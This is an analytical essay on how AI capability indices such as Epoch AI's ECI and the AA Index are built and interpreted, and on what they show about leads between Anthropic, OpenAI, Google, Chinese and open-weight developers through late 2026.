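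| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older question-answering tests |

The data alone did not determine these four abilities. The table of scores was sparse, with about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The test-takers included groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, and the researchers required experts to be at least as good as less qualified people at everything. They also assumed that each new model in a family such as Claude Opus was probably better than the one before it, though contrary scores could outweigh this assumption.

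With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities. Six runs agreed on the positions of all the models and human groups, while the other four placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on Agentic Capabilities. The positions of the leading AI models didn't change, so the disagreement matters for comparing AI with people but hardly affects comparisons of today's leading developers.

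The researchers tested the four-ability version by predicting scores left out of the fit. It beat a one-dimensional version by about 1,000 points, with an uncertainty of 33, on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. It beat a four-ability version without the two assumptions by only about 107 points.

This is strong evidence against using one number for humans and AI models together. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and GPQA's science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the reverse pattern. No single scale can fit both groups, so some of the 1,000 points must come from including human test-takers, and the comparison doesn't show how much four abilities would improve predictions for AI models alone.

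Legacy QA is also of little use for comparing current developers. Nobody has run its most typical benchmarks on a leading model since mid-2024, so a new model's position on it comes mainly from the assumption that new models improve on their predecessors. That assumption could also affect comparisons on the other abilities when a new model has few results.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

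Researchers have disagreed about how many dimensions capability has since they first applied factor analysis to language models. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, while David Ilić found one general factor. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

Part of the disagreement is about which factors to count. Some rules keep any factor that explains more variance than a single benchmark does, while parallel analysis keeps only those that explain more than factors from random data would. The ADeLe Team, a research group with its own method of rating AI systems, points out that another part comes from the choice of models and tests. Factor analysis can find an ability only if the models differ in it. If every model in a study can write grammatical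 English, or if none can plan a month-long project, that ability won't appear as a factor, however important it is.

How a researcher converts the scores also matters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 open-weight models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Construct validity means that a test measures what it claims to measure. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Larger models scored higher on this factor, so Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size.

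Kearns then built a version that corrected the scores for guessing, used an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, and let a model's size influence its abilities. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. When he left out model size but kept the converted scores, the shares were almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to have come from converting the scores. A similar conversion had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 92%.

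Kearns's version also predicted scores on hidden question sets with a lower average error than a PCA-based method, 1.16 against 1.47. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that his three large factors describe the models better.

The ADeLe Team proposes defining abilities in advance rather than extracting them from scores. Its method rates how much each test question demands of 18 capabilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and then estimates how demanding a question each model can handle. Given two questions from unfamiliar tasks, one that a model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the method correctly identified which was which 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The 18 capabilities don't change when new models arrive, which is an advantage over the ECI, but experts still had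 to choose them. The published tests cover 15 models, the newest from early 2025.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Even a very strong general factor wouldn't show why benchmark scores rise together. Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the *deep* world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the *contingent* world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve many at once because customers want models that can do many things.

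AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which looks more like the deep world.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether or not a single general capability lay behind them. Research on human intelligence faces a similar difficulty. Krakauer notes that psychologists have long observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but they disagree about why. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise because each test draws on many small abilities, some of which are shared between tests. In that case, a general factor would be a useful summary of the scores but would not correspond to a single thing in the mind.

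Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, because a general ability ought to make some of that data unnecessary. This isn't conclusive either, since training on specialised data might also improve other abilities.

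Burnham suggests telling the two worlds apart by testing models on something unusual that they haven't seen in training, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. They should in the deep world, but much less closely in the contingent world, because no developer would have worked on that ability. Outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual, however, because they don't know what was in the training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the tests people hear about may make AI look less general than it is.

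A developer could test the idea more directly by giving one copy of a model extra training in coding, leaving another copy alone, and comparing the two on mathematics, science and image tasks. Large gains outside coding would support the deep explanation. Public benchmark tables can't replace this experiment, because developers usually change many things between models.

The answer affects what a lead on an index means. In the deep world, a developer with a large lead should also be ahead on untested tasks. In the contingent world, the lead covers the tested tasks and others that developers have worked on in the same way, and a rival could be ahead in a neglected area.

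### When is one number enough to compare two developers?

A single index most reliably predicts which of two models will score higher on a benchmark when the gap between their index values is large. The table shows how often the model with the higher ECI would score higher on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty halfway between the two models' ECI values. It assumes that each model's score typically differs from its expected value by 10 percentage points, as in the 2025 fit, and that these differences are independent and follow a bell curve.

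| Lead in ECI points | Expected gap in percentage points | Chance that the leader scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 57% |
| 2 | 5 | 64% |
| 5 | 12 | 81% |
| 10 | 24 | 96% |

A model with a 10-point ECI lead will probably score higher on almost any benchmark of suitable difficulty. With a 1-point lead, the chance of scoring higher is only slightly better than even, even if both ECI values are exactly right. A single number is a fair summary when comparing models released a year or two apart, because the newer one will usually be better at nearly everything.

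Small leads are harder to interpret because a model's departures from its general level aren't independent across benchmarks. If a follower's model is unusually good at agentic coding, it will probably beat the leader's model on most agentic coding benchmarks. A software company should then choose that model, even if it is two points behind on an index.

An index can also put one developer ahead of another only because they have different strengths. Suppose two developers' models have the same average ability across coding and mathematics, but the first scores 6 points above that average on coding benchmarks and 6 points below it on mathematics benchmarks, and the second does the reverse. If the index gives equal weight to each of 12 coding benchmarks and 6 mathematics benchmarks, the first model will come out 4 points ahead. With equal numbers of each, the two would tie. Neither result would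 show that each developer leads by 12 points in one of the subjects.

This is most likely to matter at the top of the table, where several developers with different priorities have similar scores, as when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the AA Index. Zhu recommends comparing models released at around the same time and publishing the separate benchmark results alongside the index, because they contain information the index leaves out. Domain-specific ECI scores can provide some of that information when the separate results have too many gaps to compare directly.

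## Does a point on the scale always mean the same amount of capability?

To say which developer leads an index, we only need the numbers to be in the right order. A scale that gives only the order is an *ordinal scale*. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by an hour. On an *interval scale*, equal differences also represent equal amounts of what is being measured. The increase in temperature from 10°C to 20°C is the same as from 20°C to 30°C.

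Saying that a lead has grown or shrunk means comparing two differences, which requires an interval scale, where a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere. The two leads usually lie at different heights on the scale, as when both developers have improved since last year and this year's lead is higher up. If a point there represents more or less capability than a point lower down, a lead of more points may not be a larger lead in capability.

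*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ordinal from interval scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order preserves it. On an interval scale, the only changes allowed are multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The paper gives a capability score from an item response model as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. Psychometricians disagree about this, and some hold that any order-preserving change to the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

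### One lead on three scales

Suppose the leader's model scores 60% on a benchmark and the follower's scores 50%. A year later, their new models score 90% and 80%. The table shows the lead measured in three ways. The second uses the *logit* of the score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), which is the scale in the ECI's equation.

| Scale | First lead | Later lead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 | None |
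| Logit | 0.41 | 0.81 | Doubled |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.18 | 0.12 | Fell by about a third |

All three scales rank the four results in the same order, with higher values for better models, and each has a sensible interpretation. In percentage points, the leader completes 10 more tasks out of every 100 on both occasions. On the logit scale, the leader's odds of success are 1.5 times the follower's at first and 2.25 times later. On the logarithmic scale, the leader completes 20% more tasks than the follower at first and 12.5% more later.

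Someone who has to find and repair every failure might prefer the logit scale, because it reflects the fall in the leader's failure rate from four fifths of the follower's to half. Someone who earns a fixed fee per completed task would prefer percentage points. Both scales rank the leader's model higher.

Data from a single benchmark don't settle the matter. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the ECI's S-shaped curve turns these leads into about 4 and 8 points, but they are equal on the straight line that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found to work about as well. The disagreement should be smaller in a full index, because models that score 80% and 90% on one benchmark will be near the middle of the curve on harder ones, where the two shapes almost coincide.

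### The case against a capability scale

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. He distinguishes the link between a test result and what the test measures from the link between that and what we care about. Loose links are enough for ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. A claim about amounts needs both links to be almost as tight as a law of physics.

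A model that scores 20% on a benchmark isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 10%. How much an extra point matters also depends on the task. An autopilot may become usable only when its score rises from 99% to 99.99%, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs in even 1% of its attempts would already be extraordinary.

Elo ratings do better, because a given rating difference means the same chance of winning whether the opponent is a beginner or a master. But a competitor can win often without being much better. Lewis imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, where Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, so her rating will be far above Bob's. An employer who can only detect differences of 50% will often choose Bob, so their ratings will be close, even though Alice is still 10% more productive. Similarly,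 on AA-Briefcase, the Elo-rated test in the AA Index, judges who could detect smaller differences should widen the rating gaps between models even if the models' work hadn't changed.

Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Traditional IQ tests rank people by their total scores, then assign values that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The gap between 85 and 100 therefore equals the gap between 130 and 145 by definition, not because anyone has found that the two represent the same amount of intelligence. In the ECI, the logistic curve sets the spacing. It places a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty if the model scores 27%, level with it at 50%, and two units above it at 88%. The curve's shape therefore makes the rise from 50% to 88% count for twice as many units as the rise from 27% to 50%.

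The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has this shape, though it may be shifted or stretched. If we assume only that better models never have lower expected scores, each benchmark's curve can have a different shape. Psychometricians call this Mokken scaling. It gives only an ordinal scale, because any change to the capability values that keeps the models in the same order fits equally well.

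Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so discarding the distances between models hardly changes the overall picture. He is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the models. People design new tests to separate current models, and since 2024 many of these tests have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which newer models are especially good. He finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones.

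This could mean that the scale has gradually come to favour the strengths of recent models, so that a 5-point lead in 2026 measures something different from a 5-point lead in 2023. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really be better at telling models apart, and older ones may look shallow only because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum. School testing has a similar problem. When researchers link tests for children of different ages, pupils' progress appears to speed up or slow down as they get older, depending on the method used.

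A reply to the post points out that measuring temperature was also difficult. Thermometers based on different physical effects can agree at 0°C and 100°C, where their makers calibrate them to match, and disagree elsewhere. Scientists and engineers deal with this by building models that predict the outcomes they need and constantly checking that the predictions still hold. By that standard, a capability index can be useful even if a point on its scale doesn't always mean exactly the same amount of capability.

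This is a good defence of using the ECI for prediction, but it doesn't make the intervals equal. An index built with a different curve would have to match the ECI at its two anchor models, but could give different scores above 150, where the leading models now are. The commenter also thinks the question of how capable an AI is in general is too broad, and would rather test for specific abilities. Another commenter wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis.

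### What Epoch AI claims for its points

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It also says that the slope of a trend has no meaning by itself, but a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress.

The equation gives this claim a definite meaning, since each ECI point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. Lewis objects that the factor differs between benchmarks, so a point has no single value in odds. This matters less than he suggests for comparing leads, because under the equation a lead that is twice as large in ECI points is also twice as large in log-odds on any one benchmark, steep or shallow. The claim is therefore coherent if the curve is right and log-odds are what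 we want to measure.

Real scores follow the equation only roughly. The table shows three pairs of OpenAI models from Epoch AI's 2025 data, with the two models in each pair about 6 ECI points apart.

| Models | ECI gap | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024) | 6.2 | 1% and 6% | No results |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini (medium) | 5.7 | 38% and 78% | 6% and 19% |
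| GPT-5 mini (high) and GPT-5 (medium) | 5.9 | 87% and 87% | 20% and 25% |

On OTIS Mock AIME, the second gap is eight times the first in percentage points. But in both pairs, the better model's odds of a correct answer are about six times the other's, though this estimate is rough because a score of 1% is heavily rounded. The ECI predicts that the two ratios will be similar. The third pair doesn't fit, because GPT-5 has no advantage over GPT-5 mini on OTIS Mock AIME and only a small one on FrontierMath. Its overall lead may come mostly from subjects other than mathematics.

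Distances on the scale didn't match how impressive people found the advances in the one comparison that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* discusses. In a version of the fit that included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 of the paper's units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, but many people found the later step less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the distances come from the statistical model and didn't have to match anyone's impressions. One disputed example isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

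### Tying the scale to the length of tasks

A scale would be easier to trust if its points corresponded to something outside it. The Rosetta Stone paper tries to relate its scale to the *time horizon* from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models mostly on software tasks. METR records how long each task takes skilled people, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

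The researchers randomly chose about 60% of the models in METR's data and used them to fit a straight line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. They kept the other 40% for validation. Estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm (R² = 0.85).

They then repeated the exercise with single benchmarks, excluding 20 of the 38 because they shared fewer than five models with METR's data. The other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, meaning they predicted worse than always guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high value is easy to get by chance with so few.

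The fitted line was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with C in the paper's units. The time horizon doubles each time C rises by 0.19, or about 4.5 ECI points. This is close to Epoch AI's own rule of thumb from the launch of the index, which was 5 points per doubling.

The result is good evidence that the ECI measures something of practical interest, and does so better than most single benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence that a point always means the same amount of capability. One reason is that the researchers fitted the logarithm of the time horizon. At 5 points per doubling, a 10-point lead might mean a time horizon of 4 hours against 1 hour, or of 16 hours against 4. These leads are equal on the logarithmic scale, but the first is 3 hours and the second is 12. The regression doesn't show whether capability grows with the hours or with their logarithm.

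Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which seems implausible. He suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the time horizon is the better scale. This argument rests on what seems reasonable, and a high R² does not strengthen it.

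R² can also be high when the relationship is curved. ECI values have a correlation of 0.97 with plain ranks, which contain no information about distances. That corresponds to an R² of 0.94, higher than the 0.85 for time horizons. The two figures come from different sets of models, but they show that a scale can fit a straight line closely even if its intervals mean nothing.

The time horizon is not fully independent of the ECI's assumptions either, because METR also fits logistic curves to success rates, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether tasks get harder for AI in proportion to that logarithm. They refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve. The curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks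 better than the straight line did on all twelve of their measures.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI models whatever their length. Increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If one developer's best model had a horizon of 4 minutes and another's had one of 15, the second developer's lead would look large on METR's chart, but the two models' success rates would differ very little.

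Nguyen and Fithian measure difficulty on a logit scale, so their exact distances depend on the same kind of assumption as the ECI's. The flat stretch depends less on that assumption, because if a model succeeds about equally often on 4-minute and 15-minute tasks, no reasonable rescaling will make those tasks very different in difficulty.

They also found that their estimates of each model's general ability, once rescaled, almost matched METR's published time horizons and were closer to them than their own corrected horizons were. METR's method may therefore measure general success on its tasks as much as the length of task a model can manage. This could partly explain why the ECI predicted time horizons so well, since the ECI also estimates ability from success on tests.

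### Why leads on the AA Index must shrink near the top

The AA Index has a maximum of 100, so the largest possible lead shrinks as the follower's score rises. A leader can be up to 50 points ahead of a follower at 50, but at most 5 points ahead of one at 95.

The effect begins long before the limit. In the table, the leader's odds of success on a test are always 2.25 times the follower's, so its advantage on the logit scale is constant.

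| Follower's score | Leader's score | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 6 |
| 20% | 36% | 16 |
| 50% | 69% | 19 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

If both developers improved steadily and the leader's advantage in odds stayed the same, the lead on the index would widen and then narrow, which could look like the follower catching up. The lead could widen again when harder tests replaced the old ones. A lead that shrinks as scores rise towards the maximum is therefore weak evidence that the follower is catching up.

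AA-Briefcase is scored by Elo rating, while the other tests in the AA Index are scored in percentages. Elo is a rescaled logit scale, so a constant advantage in winning odds adds the same number of index points until a model reaches the top of the permitted range. On the percentage tests, a constant advantage in odds adds fewer points as scores approach 100%. The AA Index averages both kinds of result.

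### What survives a change of scale

Squaring every ECI value, or applying any other transformation that keeps the models in the same order, would change the size of every lead. The top model would stay the same, and so would the dates on which followers overtook leaders.

Lags are still meaningful if the scale is unevenly spaced, because measuring them only requires knowing when one model passed another. Since they are measured in units of time, we can also say that a lag has halved. Uneven spacing doesn't affect the number of times first place has changed, or the number of models ranked between two rivals, but the latter depends heavily on how often companies release models. A company that split one big upgrade into a hundred small ones would add 99 places to the ranking without advancing any further.

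Claims that a lead has doubled, or has fallen from 12 points to 8, generally don't hold when scores are converted to another scale that preserves their order. The one exception is that a lead has grown on every such scale if the leader improves while the follower stands still or gets worse, because the new gap contains the old one. For example, a lead of 60% against 50% that becomes 90% against 50% has certainly grown. This rarely applies to AI developers, because followers usually improve too.

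Requiring a claim to hold under every possible change to the scale is perhaps too strict. Lewis concedes that capability is closer to being linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the power of 250. Suppose we are confident only that a point near 160 represents between half and twice as much capability as a point near 140. A lead that went from 4 points near 140 to 10 points near 160 would then equal between 5 and 20 points near 140, so it has grown. A lead that went from 4 points to 6 would equal between 3 and 12, so it may have grown or shrunk.

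For a weighted average like the AA Index, even the ranking of models can depend on the scale used for each test. Suppose one model scores 60% and 80% on two equally weighted tests, and another scores 50% and 90%. Their average percentages are equal, but the second model leads if we average logits, and the first leads if we average logarithms. Changing the scale of the tests can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on at least one test. Changing the scale of the finished index doesn't affect the ranking.

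## How far ahead is the leader on these indices?

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart on the ECI, and the best Chinese and open-weight models were about five points behind them. Such leads can double or disappear within weeks, so any report of one needs to give the date and name the models compared.

### How to compute a lead

A lead on a given date is easy to calculate, but people can disagree about which model is a developer's best and what counts as released.

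The choice of effort setting can reverse a lead. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it by one point at maximum effort but trails it by eight at low effort. The two companies' "low" settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning, which is one reason to compare models at their maximum.

The size of a developer's lead can also depend on whether you count a model that most people can't use. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its highest score, 60, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time. The best available model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56. Counting Fable 5 therefore made Anthropic's lead over every other developer four points larger.

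Fable 5's score on the AA Index also depends partly on Opus 4.8, which took over on roughly 8% of the tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests, and evaluators could either send these to Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. Using the fallback comes closer to what a customer with it switched on would get, but it credits Fable 5 with another model's answers.

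Fallbacks can also affect comparisons when the tasks that used them are left out of a score. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* noted that OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks and Anthropic's only 113, because the leaderboard had left out nine that used a fallback model. If those nine were unusually easy or hard, the two scores aren't quite comparable.

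Some models are available only to approved customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to vetted security customers. Leaving such models out makes a comparison easier to check, since outsiders can test every model in it. But the comparison then measures the lead in public products, which may differ from the lead in what the companies have built.

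### The leading developers

The table gives each developer's best model in the ECI data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 |
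| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5 to 158.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4 to 157.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2 to 154.0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied, since their intervals almost coincided. Six developers, three American and three Chinese, were about four points below them and within about two points of one another. Google's best model was from its smaller and cheaper Flash line, because the newest Pro model in the data dated from February. Google's position therefore depended partly on when it released its larger models.

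The order at the top soon changed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI gave it 167 points, against 165 for the new model Anthropic released that week. On version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's AA Index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53, although Fable 5.1 had led by five points under an older version a week earlier, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported. Meta was third among developers, with 48 points. The average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1.

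Anthropic's one-point lead on the AA Index in late October was also short-lived. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, and Anthropic won it back in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That was eight points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, so the eight-point gap measures Anthropic's lead over OpenAI for only a few weeks.

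### How often first place changes hands

First place on the ECI changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, but often one OpenAI model replaced another. By a count of the record holders in the September data, first place passed from one developer to another only nine times. From the day GPT-4 lost first place to the day Claude Fable 5 took it, OpenAI had the top model 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%. OpenAI's o1 held first place the longest in that period, for a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

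The margins were also small. New leaders beat the previous record by a median of two points, and only o1-mini and o1 beat it by more than four. Both were early OpenAI *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro.

The margins are so narrow that refitting the index can change who held the record. In the table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points and was in first place for two weeks in February and March. By September, its score had fallen to 154.6, below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which put OpenAI first for those two weeks instead. The number of recorded lead changes is therefore a good sign that the top models were close, but not an exact count of real ones.

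### Open-weight and closed models

A lead jumps whenever either side releases a model, so a claim about a whole period should use an average. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI averaged the gap between open-weight and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the highest ECI of any model released by then and subtracted the highest ECI of any open-weight model. The average was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

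The daily gaps varied considerably. On 1 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 9.5 points ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, which cut the gap to 6.1 points. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which raised it to 7.8. A commentator could therefore have made the gap look small, without misstating it, by choosing the figure for 21 April.

In Epoch AI's May table, Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points (90% interval 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 (155.8 to 167.5). These intervals overlap, but the September ones don't, partly because the newer method removes uncertainty that the two models share. The estimated gap also grew from 7.8 to 10.7 points, although neither model had changed. Repeating the daily calculation for the same five months with the September values gives an average gap of a little over 9 points. That is still within Epoch AI's original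 interval, but it shows that estimates of past gaps can change.

Epoch AI also measured how far the best open-weight model lags behind the best model overall in time. For each day, it found the most recent date when the best model then available was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then. The lag averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

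The increase from three months to four is hard to interpret because the stricter rule for catching up, which requires a higher ECI than the earlier leader's, adds two months by itself.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models. The lag can be longer on single benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it is about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, but the test is based on 60 photos, so the result is weak evidence about models in general.

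The gap narrowed over the summer. On 1 September, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, was about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra appeared two days later with 167 points. If Kimi K3's score had not changed, it was then about 10 points behind the leader.

The lag can look quite different on the AA Index. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched each leading open-weight model with the first closed model that had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 points and was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. By the same rule, GLM-5.2 is seven months behind on Epoch AI's September data, because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed its level in November 2025. Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, was about 9 or 10 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on both indices.

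### From points to months

The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI calculated this rate by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between then and June 2026. A separate line through ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out, and found that the frontier's rate of growth had increased by 90%. Both analyses found that progress sped up in 2024, but the new one divides the models by type, so it can't show by itself that reasoning models caused the change.

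The newer trend line, fitted without GPT-6 Astra, has predicted well so far. Extended to 3 September 2026, it gives about 165 points for the next record, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is within that interval.

At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points, yet Epoch AI puts open-weight models only four months behind. Most of the difference comes from the lenient rule for what counts as catching up, since the stricter rule gives six months. The rest can arise because the calculation assumes steady progress, while the frontier moves in jumps. For example, the trend line reached Kimi K2.6's 151.6 points in mid-September 2025, but the actual frontier stayed near 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Epoch AI's method therefore treats Kimi K2.6 as level with the frontier for two months longer. Dividing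 a lead by the trend gives only a rough estimate of the lag, so it's better to look up when earlier models reached the follower's level.

### The United States and China

Epoch AI has also used the ECI to compare American and Chinese models. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

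That average is more than twice the three-month lag for open-weight models over nearly the same period. One reason is that some of the best open-weight models in those years were American. In July 2024, for example, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which has 129.0 points in the September 2026 data. The best Chinese model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, has 125.3.

The two estimates also seem to measure the lag from different starting points. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first Chinese model to pass o1-mini and o1-preview, which were released four months earlier. That fits the four-month minimum for China. Under the rule for open-weight models, however, the lag would begin on the last day that o1-mini was the best model, in mid-December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 would be only about five weeks behind. Lags measured from a model's release shouldn't be compared directly with lags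 measured from the end of its time in first place.

As of 1 September 2026, the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind when it came out in July. A follower's lag grows daily until it releases a better model, so by September the lag was nearly six months.

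The American lead at that point came from two companies. Kimi K3 was level with Google's best model and slightly ahead of those from xAI and Meta, though the intervals for all of these models overlap. The United States led as a country, but this does not mean that American developers in general were ahead of Chinese ones.

### The US government's estimate

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI compared the overall capabilities of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five domains, using a method inspired by item response theory. It then fitted trend lines over time by least squares (CAISI, 2026).

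According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), CAISI used the one-parameter version of the item response model. In this version, tasks differ in difficulty but all have the same slope:

chance of solving a task = σ(capability − difficulty)

On CAISI's published scale, a 200-point increase triples the odds of success on any task, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it 75% of the time after that increase. This is close to the Elo scale, on which 200 points multiply the odds of winning by about 3.2. On the ECI, a given lead multiplies the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks.

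A single slope makes the scale easier to explain, but it gives a task with erratic results the same slope as one that separates models cleanly. The ECI allows for that difference by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark, which requires more data.

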